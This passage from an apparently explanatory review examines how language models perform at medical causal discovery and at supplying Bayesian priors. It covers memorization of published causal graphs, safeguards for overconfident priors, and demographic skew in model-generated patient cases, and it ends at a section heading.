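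The method also failed a test on a known cause. It found no cause for FEV1/FVC, although smoking is the main cause of COPD in many countries and doctors diagnose COPD from a low FEV1/FVC. Kabus and colleagues describe this result as an example of the method's caution. Caution would explain the result if many sets of candidate causes had passed but had no member in common, as happened in the test of thinking speed. But all seven sets failed for FEV1/FVC, with p-values of 0.003 or less. The set of true causes should have passed if those causes were among the candidates and the method's conditions held, so the failure suggests that a condition was broken or a cause was missing.

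The team reports p-values only for these seven non-empty sets, not for the empty one. The empty set has no slopes to compare, and the prompts didn't state an average for any target. In the original method, an empty set that passes cancels every link for that target. Real smokers at a COPD clinic would probably have worse lungs than the other two groups, so the empty set might well fail for lung function, but the published results don't show whether it does.

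### What stability across prompts can mean

Peters and colleagues compare environments in which something has changed in the people or cells under study, whereas two prompts differ only in their text. A stable slope therefore means that the model applied the same association whatever population the prompt described. A model that had learned "smoking lowers gas transfer" as a fixed rule, and adjusted its other associations to fit the description, could produce the smoking link even if the rule were false. A true cause could also fail the test because the words "obesity clinic" changed the model's answers.

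If the descriptions had changed only the candidates' averages and every relation were linear, all the sets would have passed and the method would have returned nothing.

The choice of populations also violates a condition set by Peters and colleagues, who allow researchers to divide one dataset into environments by a variable only if the target doesn't influence that variable. The first COPD prompt describes patients at a COPD clinic, while the other two don't say that anyone has COPD. People attend such a clinic because their lung function is poor, so the target influences who belongs to the first population.

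The team also fixed the direction of every link in advance by choosing which variables could be causes. That choice matters for blood markers such as sGFAP, a protein that enters the blood when certain brain cells are damaged. The damage could both raise the protein level and make a patient's hands clumsy, in which case removing the protein from the blood would not improve dexterity.

Kabus and colleagues call their results "candidate" links that are consistent with the model's answers, and describe the associations as "model-implied rather than empirical". They call the pollution link tentative and the sGFAP link exploratory, and say that an empty result isn't evidence against a causal relation. Running the same test on records from several real COPD cohorts would be a reasonable next step for the smoking link.

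### Asking the model for direct causes

A more common approach is to ask a model outright whether one variable causes another. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested this with 12 open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used six published causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Four were medical, covering lung disease (AsiaM), COVID-19, liver disease (Hepar2) and the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders (Munin1). The other two described a river and a coal gasifier. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked each model whether the first directly causes the second and how confident it was. They used five styles of prompt, for a total of about 2.5 million questions.

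An arrow represents a direct effect. Exposure affects the test result only by causing infection, so there should be no arrow from exposure to the test.

The models drew far too many arrows. In the next table, precision is the share of a model's arrows that appear in the published graph, and recall is the share of the published graph's arrows that the model also drew. The figures are averages for the five largest models.

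| Medical graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (7 variables) | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| COVID-19 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Hepar2 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Munin1 (186 variables) | 0.02 | 0.48 |

About nine in ten of the arrows proposed for the liver graph were absent from the published version. High precision is difficult on large graphs because few of the possible pairs are directly linked, but the errors also followed a pattern.

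| Pair without a direct link from first to second | Judged to be a direct cause | Share of these errors with stated confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| First causes second through another variable | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Second directly causes first | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models were more likely to invent a direct link between variables that were causally related in some other way. These percentages mostly reflect Munin1, which accounts for more than four fifths of the questions. But indirect pairs had a higher error rate than other pairs on all six graphs, and reversed pairs had a higher rate on five. The last row includes pairs that share a common cause, like oxygen and death in the opening example. Kumar and colleagues don't report these pairs separately, so their results don't show how often confounding led to this error.

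The models tended to state higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Agreement between the five prompt styles separated them better, with an AUC of 0.77 for the larger models, but six graphs were too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Keeping only the larger models' arrows with at least 80% agreement raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, which means two thirds of the remaining arrows were still missing from the published graphs.

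Asking about both directions at once didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test, four models chose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". Llama 3.3 70B found 80% of the true arrows, up from 8%, but it added so many false ones that its graphs became less accurate overall.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about detail rather than mistakes about medicine. Each graph is one group's account of a subject, and another group might have left out an intermediate variable and drawn a direct arrow. This could explain many of the indirect errors, but it explains reversed arrows less well.

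### Familiar graphs and new ones

A model may also do well because the answer was in its training data. Kumar and colleagues gave each model a graph's source and a description of its subject, asked it to list the graph's variables, and flagged it if it reproduced nearly all of them. They flagged five models, all on AsiaM. Llama 3.3 70B then reproduced the whole graph with one error. Larger models also had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on AsiaM, so part of that advantage may come from memorization. The excess of false arrows appeared on the other five graphs too.

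Srivastava and colleagues ran similar tests on models including GPT-4. Given only a dataset's name, the model perfectly listed the variables of a well-known cancer graph, which it could hardly have done by reasoning about cancer. The researchers then tested models on graphs from studies published after the models' training data ended. One way of questioning a model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.93 on the old Asia graph but only 0.54 on a new Alzheimer's graph of similar size. Part of the drop may be because the subject is harder, since the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed considerably.

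### "Causal parrots" and the replies

Researchers were already asking whether the previous generation of language models reasoned about causes or repeated causal claims from their training text. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got 97% of answers right on a test of cause and effect between pairs of variables, 13 points better than the best earlier method. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that models can succeed in this way by repeating causal facts from their training text. A scientist can discover that altitude lowers temperature by analysing measurements from many places, whereas a language model can get the same fact from an encyclopaedia, and it can pick up false claims from its training text in the same way.

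Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem that observational data can't determine causal relations without further assumptions. They illustrate this with a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth could explain. Text contains causal statements as well as observations, so a model trained on the sentence "wealth explains both" can answer correctly without inferring anything from the numbers. They conjecture that a model gives a correct causal answer only when its training text contained the fact. They acknowledge that proving this would be extremely difficult because it would require tracing the facts in the training data.

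Their experiments gave mixed support. On questions such as "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right, though GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the questions. After a few worked examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered every question in a set that included invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Because these words are invented, the model must have used the premises in the prompt rather than recalled facts about them. Following stated premises is still a different skill from discovering what causes a disease.

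Repetition may still be useful in medicine. If textbooks say that smoking damages the lungs because decades of research established it, a model that repeats the statement gives good information. Srivastava and colleagues make this point, and one of them, Amit Sharma, also co-wrote the optimistic study with the 97% result. But a research question usually involves some relations that nobody has settled, and for those the model may have nothing reliable to repeat.

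### Combining a model's judgments with data

Data and model judgments tend to fail in different places, which is the main argument for combining them. Srivastava and colleagues tested a simple combination on an expert-drawn graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, using artificial data generated from that graph. A standard statistical algorithm alone scored an F1 of 0.07, and the language model alone scored 0.60. When the model's arrows were fixed and the algorithm could add more, the score was 0.71. On a larger COVID-19 graph with 63 variables, no method scored above 0.07.

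An algorithm that must keep the causal arrows a language model proposes will also keep the wrong ones. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's influence. Three statistical algorithms first analyse the data, and the program accepts any result on which all three agree. The program then checks the language model against 30 of these results to estimate how far to trust it, and consults the model only about disputed pairs of variables where its answer could change the outcome.

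With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the combination did better than data or model alone on five of six standard graphs, and tied for a perfect score on the smallest. The next table counts the arrows a user would have to add, remove or reverse to correct each graph.

| Graph | Best algorithm using data alone | Best method using the model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46 true arrows) | 8 | 44 | 5 |
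| Win95pts, printer faults (112 true arrows) | 40 | 147 | 28 |

These are old public graphs, and Srivastava and colleagues found signs that GPT-4 had memorized parts of Alarm. Memorization could inflate the combination's results, but it evidently wasn't enough for the model to do well alone. Peng and colleagues also built a new 15-variable graph about an airport, on which the combination again came first or tied. One weakness is that the 30 test questions come from pairs on which the algorithms agreed. A model could do well on those and worse on the disputed pairs, where its vote affects the result.

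*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) limits the model's influence further. Its program uses the model's guesses only to choose which statistical tests to run first, and the result of each test depends only on the data. Accurate guesses improved performance by up to 30%, and even with bad guesses the program still converges on the right graph as the amount of data grows. That guarantee assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. If nobody had recorded severity in the oxygen example, a larger sample would make the misleading link between oxygen and death look more certain.

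## Using model-derived associations in medical research

Medical researchers often need to know the size of an association but have too few patients to measure it well. Some now supplement their data with a language model's estimate, which they use as a prior. The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains that Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood, which summarizes the study's data. The result is a posterior, an updated distribution for the quantity of interest.

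### How prior and data combine

Suppose the doctors at the imaginary clinic want to know how much a breathlessness score rises with smoking. They measure smoking in standard deviations, and the variation in the score that smoking doesn't explain has a variance σ² of 1. The true slope is 0.2. A language model suggests 0.5, with a standard deviation τ of 0.1. If both sources of information follow bell curves, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

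posterior mean = (m/τ² + n × b/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Here m is the centre of the prior, b is the slope estimated from the data alone, and n is the number of patients. Because 1/τ² is 100, the model's figure has the same weight as data from 100 patients. If the first 20 patients give a slope of 0.2, the posterior mean is (50 + 4) / 120 = 0.45, close to the model's wrong figure of 0.5.

Even a wrong prior can help when there are very few patients, because an estimate from a handful of people may be further off than the prior is. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu derive the sample size at which this stops being true:

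n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

Here δ is the distance between the centre of the prior and the truth, which is 0.3, so n* = 1 / (0.09 − 0.02), or about 14. The prior reduces the average squared error with up to 14 patients, but beyond that the doctors would do better without it. If δ is less than about 1.4 times τ, the denominator is negative and the prior helps at every sample size. The formula assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated and that σ² is known.

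The next table compares the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for two priors with the same wrong centre.

| Patients | No prior | Prior with τ = 0.1 | Prior with τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.267 | 0.265 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.095 |

The wider prior is better in every row because its stated uncertainty matches its error. The width of a prior can therefore matter as much as its centre, and language models usually produce intervals that are too narrow. The doctors can't calculate n* in advance, since δ depends on the true slope they are trying to find.

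Using no prior is also an easy standard to beat. Statisticians often centre a prior on zero, which pulls every estimate towards "no association" and makes it more stable when data are scarce. The model's prior does better than a zero-centred prior of the same width only if its guess is closer to the truth than zero is. In the example, the model's guess of 0.5 is 0.3 away from the true slope, while zero is only 0.2 away. The model's prior would therefore do worse than the zero-centred one at every sample size, including those where it does better than no prior. A favourable result means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the model's prior with.

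### Fewer patients in a cancer trial?

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, tested priors on the control group of a prostate cancer trial, which had 468 patients at 125 sites. The task was to predict how many adverse events, such as side effects, a patient at a new site would have. Their statistical model gives each site its own rate and uses two numbers to describe how the rates vary. Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B, a medical model, supplied a prior for each number. The researchers compared these with a prior from an earlier paper that analysed the same trial.

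The team tried 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. In their results table, five of the resulting priors scored better than the rival, one scored the same and six scored worse, although the team writes that all of them beat it. They then tested the best combination with fewer patients available for fitting. With 262 patients, it scored −4.093 on a measure of predictive accuracy where higher is better, while the rival scored −4.103 with all 328. The claim that a trial could use 66 fewer patients is based on this comparison.

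The gap of 0.010 is about a tenth of the standard deviation between repeated runs. Arai and colleagues did not test the rival on a smaller sample. Llama's prior scored no better with 328 patients than with 262, so the extra 66 patients may not have improved the rival's score either. Picking the best of 12 combinations on the same patients biases the comparison further.

It is also unclear whether medical knowledge produced the improvement. The best-performing prompt never mentioned prostate cancer, and naming the disease gave no consistent benefit. The trial data are public, so the models' training data could have included analyses of them. Trials are usually sized to detect whether a drug works, and slightly better predictions of adverse events don't show that a smaller trial could do that.

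### Risk factors for heart disease

In *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus for priors on six predictors of coronary artery disease, including age, sex and cholesterol. Each model proposed a moderately informative set of priors and a weaker, wider set, with reasons. The patient data came from 303 people in the Cleveland heart disease dataset, which has been public since 1989.

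Every prior in the moderately informative sets had the same direction as the association in the data, but the sizes were less reliable. All three models' priors gave a much stronger association with age than the patient data showed, and a weaker one with sex. Each model's stated confidence was also higher for its moderately informative set (60–65%) than for its wider set. Riegler and colleagues measured the mismatch between prior and data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Claude and Gemini, the wider set fitted better, with an average mismatch of 1.07 for Claude and 1.55 for Gemini, compared with 2.15 and 4.04 for their moderately informative sets. GPT-4o mini's wider priors were so wide that they fitted worst of all.

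Some of the mismatch may come from the patients rather than the models. Riegler and colleagues point out that 46% of the patients had the disease, far more than in the general population. The regression also includes maximum heart rate, which falls with age, so it may attribute part of the effect of age to heart rate. A language model that reproduced the overall effect of age from a population study would then overstate the partial effect. The disagreement at least suggests that the models didn't simply copy the dataset's coefficients, although their training data could have included the dataset.

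GPT-4o mini and Claude gave the same prior for sex, a log odds ratio of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both cited the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, so a researcher who treated the two priors as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

None of the priors significantly improved predictions. The Brier score, an error measure, was 0.1753 for regression without a prior and between 0.1737 and 0.1749 with one. The study made no other comparison, so it doesn't show whether a zero-centred prior would have done as well. With 303 patients and only six predictors, any reasonable prior would have had little influence.

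### Survival with glioblastoma

Priors are more useful when a disease is rare. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (Evans, Felland and colleagues, 2025) compared two radiation schedules in 28 adults with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight had conventional radiation and 20 had fewer, larger doses. The study estimated the hazard ratio, which is the death rate with fewer, larger doses divided by the death rate with conventional radiation.

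ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each proposed a prior based on published trials, and a radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible. With a nearly flat prior, the estimated hazard ratio was 2.76 (95% interval 0.99 to 10.4). The chatbots' priors barely changed this result, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

The published results don't follow from the published priors, though. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from the data implies a standard error of about 0.60, while Grok's prior has a standard deviation of 0.093. The prior should therefore have about 40 times the weight of the data, and the result should be close to 1. The last column shows the results for all three chatbots using the weighted average from the start of this section.

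| Chatbot | Centre of prior | Published result | Approximate result expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 2.74 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 2.68 | 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 2.71 | 1.1 |

These figures are approximate because the data don't follow a perfect bell curve, but the approximation can't explain differences this large. Perhaps the software never applied the priors. If it had, the choice of chatbot would have mattered a great deal. With Gemini's or Grok's prior, the probability that the second schedule was worse would have been about 84% instead of the published 97.5%.

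Evans and colleagues don't say whether the patients' records were public, so it isn't clear whether the chatbots could have had access to them. They conclude that chatbots are preferable to human experts as a source of priors, but they didn't collect any priors from human experts for comparison. The treatment is also the only covariate in the analysis. If doctors gave the shorter schedule to older or frailer patients, no prior on the hazard ratio would remove that confounding.

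### Infections that no model had seen

The most convincing evidence on memorization comes from a fourth study, *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), which predicted urinary tract infections from home sensors used by people with dementia. The dataset, 371 labelled days from 78 people, is private, so the models can't have trained on it. The researchers gave each of three models 100 rewordings of a prompt, asked for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient, and mixed each model's 100 answers into one prior. Accuracy was higher than with a zero-centred prior at every sample size. The researchers estimate that the priors would have saved more than six months of collecting labels.

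Capstick and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict outcomes directly and worked out which coefficients its predictions implied. The implied coefficients differed from the ones the model gave when asked for them, and were often close to zero. For this older model, asking for the coefficients and leaving the calculation to a regression program made better use of what it had learned.

The priors also did better than an earlier method in which a language model generates artificial data for the regression. But the only alternative tested that did not use a language model was the zero-centred prior, which had a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. That is wide for standardized data, and a later experiment on diabetes shows that a narrower prior can easily outperform it.

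### A stricter test

Zou and Liu compared model-derived priors with stronger baselines, including zero-centred priors whose width a program chooses from the data. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the mean and standard deviation of each regression coefficient, then fitted the regressions to small random samples, usually 100 for each dataset and sample size.

One test of where the priors came from replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then gave every coefficient a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Gemini's means were all at or near 0. Any benefit therefore depends on the names and descriptions, but this test can't distinguish general knowledge of a subject from memory of a particular dataset.

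A second test checked whether the benefit depended on memorised data, using 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best zero-centred prior. The advantage shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. So a model can supply useful associations for data it has never seen, at least for something as heavily documented as house prices.

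When the researchers kept the variable names but shuffled the descriptions, Gemini's prior stayed almost the same on 17 of 28 datasets. If a column in a hospital database has a misleading name, the model could therefore produce a prior for the wrong variable even if the description is correct.

### Twenty answers, one mistake

The errors in the coefficients were nearly identical from one answer to the next, with an average correlation between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated draws, across the two companies' models and across rewordings. Averaging the answers therefore removes very little error. On the diabetes data described below, the distance between Gemini's answer and the true coefficients was 0.72 with one draw and 0.72 after averaging 20 draws.

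Treating the draws as independent evidence makes estimates worse. Twenty draws with a standard deviation of 0.1 would combine into a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1/√20, or 0.022. In the breathlessness example, this prior would count for as much as 2,000 patients instead of 100. With 100 real patients, the typical error would rise from 0.16 to 0.29, nearly three times the error without any prior. On the diabetes data, the 90% intervals contained 76% of the true coefficients with one Gemini draw, but 10% with 20 draws combined in this way.

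Zou and Liu attribute much of the shared error to the models' tendency to give marginal effects when the regressions needed partial ones. At the imaginary clinic, a regression that adjusts for smoking would get a prior for crowding centred on an odds ratio of 3, when the right value is 2. If the prior for smoking is also a marginal effect, the regression counts the overlap between the two effects twice.

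On the California housing data, the difference between marginal and partial effects accounted for 97% of the squared error. Gemini's answers hardly changed when the researchers gave it all the correlations between variables and explicitly asked for partial effects. Converting the answers with a formula made predictions worse on every dataset tested. On the diabetes data, the models' answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the marginal slopes and only 0.44 to 0.61 with the partial ones. But the calculation used to attribute the error to confusing marginal with partial effects was unstable there, so Zou and Liu claim this explanation only for the housing data.

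### Results on diabetes

The diabetes dataset has 442 patients, with ten measurements from each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. The table gives the average prediction error in standard deviations of that score.

| Prior | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on zero, standard deviation of 1 | 0.972 | 0.799 |
| Centred on zero, width set by the data | 0.852 | 0.772 |
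| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Claude and Gemini combined | 0.834 | 0.766 |

With 20 patients, Claude's prior appears 13% better than the first comparison prior, which Capstick and colleagues also used, but only 0.8% better than the second, a difference that could be due to chance. A narrower prior would have given almost all of the apparent gain without a language model. The combined prior did have a real advantage of 2.2%.

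A prior can outperform the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1 even if it gets the directions of the strongest associations wrong. In a separate run, Zou and Liu reversed the signs that a prior gave to the four strongest coefficients, which left its centre further from the truth than zero was. Its error was still lower, at 0.898 compared with 0.989 for the zero-centred prior. The priors in the infection study may have outperformed the zero-centred prior in the same way. They may contain real medical knowledge, but that comparison doesn't show that they do.

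### Results on breast cancer

The breast cancer task was to predict whether a breast lump was malignant from ten measurements of its cells. The baseline was again the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 patients, Claude's prior lowered the log-loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, from 0.279 to 0.247 (about 11%), while Gemini's raised it to 0.323 (about 16%). By 80 patients, Claude's prior no longer improved the predictions.

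The two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.99 on this dataset, so their coefficients were wrong in almost the same pattern. Gemini's coefficients were further from the truth, and its stated ranges were even more overconfident than Claude's. A researcher who saw the two models agree might reasonably have felt reassured about either prior, even though one helped and the other did harm.

Both medical datasets are old and appear in many tutorials, so they may have been in the models' training data. The 2026 house sales are recent enough to guard against this problem, but the study has no medical dataset that is.

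### Eighteen further datasets

Zou and Liu wrote selection rules in advance to avoid choosing favourable examples, then applied them to public data collections. This produced 18 new problems, for which Gemini supplied the priors. With 20 observations, and compared with the best zero-centred alternative, Gemini's priors reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 8.8% to 57% on four.

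Most of these problems concern subjects such as concrete, bicycle hire and air quality. Only two have medical themes, throat cancer and heart scans, and both consist of artificial records. Gemini's prior reduced the error by 2.9% on the first and increased it by 14.1% on the second. Two artificial datasets and one small model are weak evidence of how often such priors would help in medicine, but they show that the harm can be larger than the gain.

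### Letting the data set the width

One safeguard keeps the model's estimates but ignores its stated uncertainty. A program chooses the width of the prior under which the observed data are most probable. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the answer has a simple form:

τ² = average of (b_j − m_j)² − σ²/n

Here b_j is the estimate of coefficient j from the data alone, and m_j is the model's figure. σ²/n is the average squared gap between them that chance would produce if the model's figures were exactly right. With 20 patients and σ² = 1, it is 0.05. If the observed average squared gap is 0.14, τ² is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.3. If the observed average is 0.05 or less, the standard deviation is zero and the regression returns the model's figures unchanged.

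Setting a prior's width from the data protects against a prior that is both wrong and overconfident. Zou and Liu tested this method on artificial data with random coefficients, where a language model's prior knowledge cannot help. With 20 observations, Claude's original prior increased the log-loss by 0.095 compared with a zero-centred prior. Setting the width from the data reduced that increase to 0.023. On an air-quality dataset, it reduced the harm caused by Gemini's prior from 17.5% to 4.3%.

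The method doesn't correct a prior's wrong centre, so some harm remains. It can also make a good prior harmful. On the artificial throat-cancer data, it turned a gain of 2.9% into a loss of 4.4%. It also produces intervals that are too narrow, because the program sometimes sets the prior's width close to zero. With 20 patients, 90% intervals for the diabetes coefficients contained only 69% of the true values, compared with 94% for the zero-centred prior with a standard deviation of 1. This is a serious problem for anyone reporting the size of an association rather than predicting an outcome.

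A study of one association also provides very little information about how far to trust the language model. The program estimates the width of the prior by comparing many coefficients with the model's figures, and a single coefficient allows only one comparison. The only mathematical guarantee requires at least five uncorrelated predictors, and even then it is only that the method will do better than an analysis with no prior.

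### Mixing in a vague prior

The other safeguard gives the model's prior a share w of the total probability and a vague prior the rest. Statisticians already use such mixtures to bring results from earlier trials into new ones. The data then change the shares:

new share = w × L₁ / (w × L₁ + (1 − w) × L₀)

L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of the observed data under the model's prior and the vague prior. If the data conflict with the model's prior, L₁ is small and that prior's share falls. This protects against a prior centred far from the truth, provided there are enough data to reveal the error.

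With few patients, the data may not be enough to reduce the share of a misleading prior. Suppose the doctors studying breathlessness give equal shares to the model's prior, centred on 0.5, and a vague prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Twenty patients give a slope of 0.2, which is the true value. The share of the model's prior should fall, but it rises to 67%. This happens because the vague prior spreads its probability so widely that it gives little to any particular result, and 20 patients are too few to clearly rule out a slope of 0.5. If 200 patients gave the same slope, the share would drop to 29%. Zou and Liu saw something similar on the data with random coefficients, where the model's prior kept a share of about 54%, although the mixture still reduced the harm to 0.010.

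Researchers also have to choose the starting share. According to *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026), this may take expert judgment, and different choices can lead to different results. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell directly from the starting share how much the final result will depend on the outside information.

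Zou and Liu recommend the mixture over a simpler rule that accepts or rejects the model's prior outright. The rule rejected the helpful throat-cancer prior almost every time and accepted the harmful air-quality prior every time. Across the external datasets, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best strategy they compared, while the rule's was up to 13.9% above it. But those strategies didn't include a zero-centred prior whose width is set by the data. On the only two external problems with a medical theme, the published figures show that the mixture did worse than the best zero-centred prior, which uses no language model, by about 4% on the throat-cancer data and about 9% on the heart-scan data.

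Comparing a prior with the data cannot reveal an error that both contain. If doctors tend to miss chest infections in people from crowded homes, the clinic's records will understate the association between crowding and infection, and so may the medical papers that a model learned from. The prior and the data would then agree, and under both safeguards this agreement would count as a reason for trust.

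### Fixing the prior in advance

A researcher can get a new prior from a chatbot in seconds, which makes it easy to keep asking until one gives the desired result. Trying several prompts and reporting the best has the same effect, even if the researcher doesn't intend to mislead. In January 2026, the FDA announced draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials of drugs and biological products (Federal Register, 2026). According to *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, the agency's position is that researchers should specify their priors before collecting data, and document and justify any later change.

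To fix a language model's prior in advance, researchers would save the model's version, the exact prompt and every reply before the first patient enrols. They could also name the priors they will compare it with, including one centred on zero with its width set by the data. The four medical studies that favoured model-derived priors all used existing data, so none shows how such a prior performs when researchers commit to it before a trial begins.

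## How unstable or false associations can mislead clinicians

Bayes' theorem applies to a single patient as well as to a study. Before ordering a test, a doctor estimates how likely a disease is, partly from its associations with characteristics such as age, sex and housing. The test result raises or lowers that estimate, and the doctor uses the new estimate to decide on treatment. A wrong association changes the estimate both before and after the test, and sometimes changes which treatment the patient gets.

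### From an association to a treatment

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the share of people with the disease who get that result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. If a test is positive in 90% of people with pneumonia and 9% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. The updating rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

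Suppose a patient at the imaginary clinic has a 5% chance of pneumonia before the test. The odds are 5/95, or 0.053, and a positive result raises them to 0.53, which is a probability of about 34%. Suppose the doctor instead consults a language model that overstates the association between crowded housing and pneumonia, and puts the starting chance at 15%. The same result then gives a probability of about 64%. A doctor who treats pneumonia whenever it is more likely than not would then prescribe antibiotics, although the correct figure would have led them to order another test.

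| Chance before the test | After a result with likelihood ratio 0.1 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 34% | 91% |
| 15% | 1.7% | 64% | 97% |

The error matters most in the middle column, because when the evidence is strong in either direction, the doctor would probably make the same decision from both starting points.

An unstable association can cause similar problems even if it is right on average. If a model estimates a probability of 5% one day and 15% the next, two identical patients may get different treatment. Such errors are realistic. Irrelevant facts shifted the risk scores in Panda and colleagues' study, and Keough's simulated patients had inflated depression scores.

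A model can also misjudge the test. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 five short cases, 100 times each. They compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges from research. The table below shows median estimates for four of the cases, before the test and after a positive result.

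| Case | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42%, then 46–65% | 72%, then 95% | 80%, then 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3%, then 3–9% | 1%, then 8% | 5%, then 50% |
| Reduced blood supply to the heart | 1–4%, then 2–11% | 3%, then 69% | 10%, then 70% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1%, then 0–8% | 26%, then 90% | 20%, then 80% |

In the heart case, GPT-4's starting estimate of 3% was right, but raising it to 69% takes a likelihood ratio of about 70, while the reference values imply one of 2 to 3. GPT-4 therefore greatly exaggerated the association between the test and the disease. In the urinary case, the question described an infection, although the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this discrepancy, but GPT-4's answer did not account for it.

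The clinicians' own estimates were also poor. GPT-4's average error was smaller than theirs both before testing and after a negative result, so a doctor who relied on the model might sometimes have replaced a bad estimate with a better one.

### Who gets the disease in generated cases

Medical teachers can use language models to write practice cases, and students who read enough of these cases may absorb the associations in them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models (OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1), which write out intermediate steps before answering. They chose 18 conditions, including HIV, colon cancer and lupus, and wrote ten prompts asking for a patient in the United States. Each model answered every prompt 100 times per condition, producing 36,000 cases in total.

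For each condition, the researchers subtracted each group's share of real US patients from its share of generated patients. The table shows the median difference across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
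| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The study repeats the method of *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), which found that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 generated were women. GPT-4 also described 966 of 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as Black. The newer models were no better overall.

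| Conditions where a share was off by more than 20 points | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For at least one racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| For gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the model, so small differences between the columns mean little. Both newer models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

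Some of the skew may arise because a model writes the most typical patient every time, but this can't explain the largest errors. An excess of 81 points means that Black patients made up at most 19% of the real cases, so the most typical patient would have come from another, larger group.

Models may also exaggerate associations between race and disease by confusing a group's risk with its share of patients. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to choose a patient's race, without giving any numbers. The group at highest risk is often not the group with the most patients. If a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 12% of the population, that group accounts for only 29% of patients. A model that always picks the highest-risk group would place every patient in it.

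Simple instructions didn't fix the problem in GPT-4. When Zack and colleagues told it to consider how common each disease is in each group, the patient cases it wrote barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it wrote too many cases about women and Black patients for every disease.

### Whether the skew reaches the diagnosis

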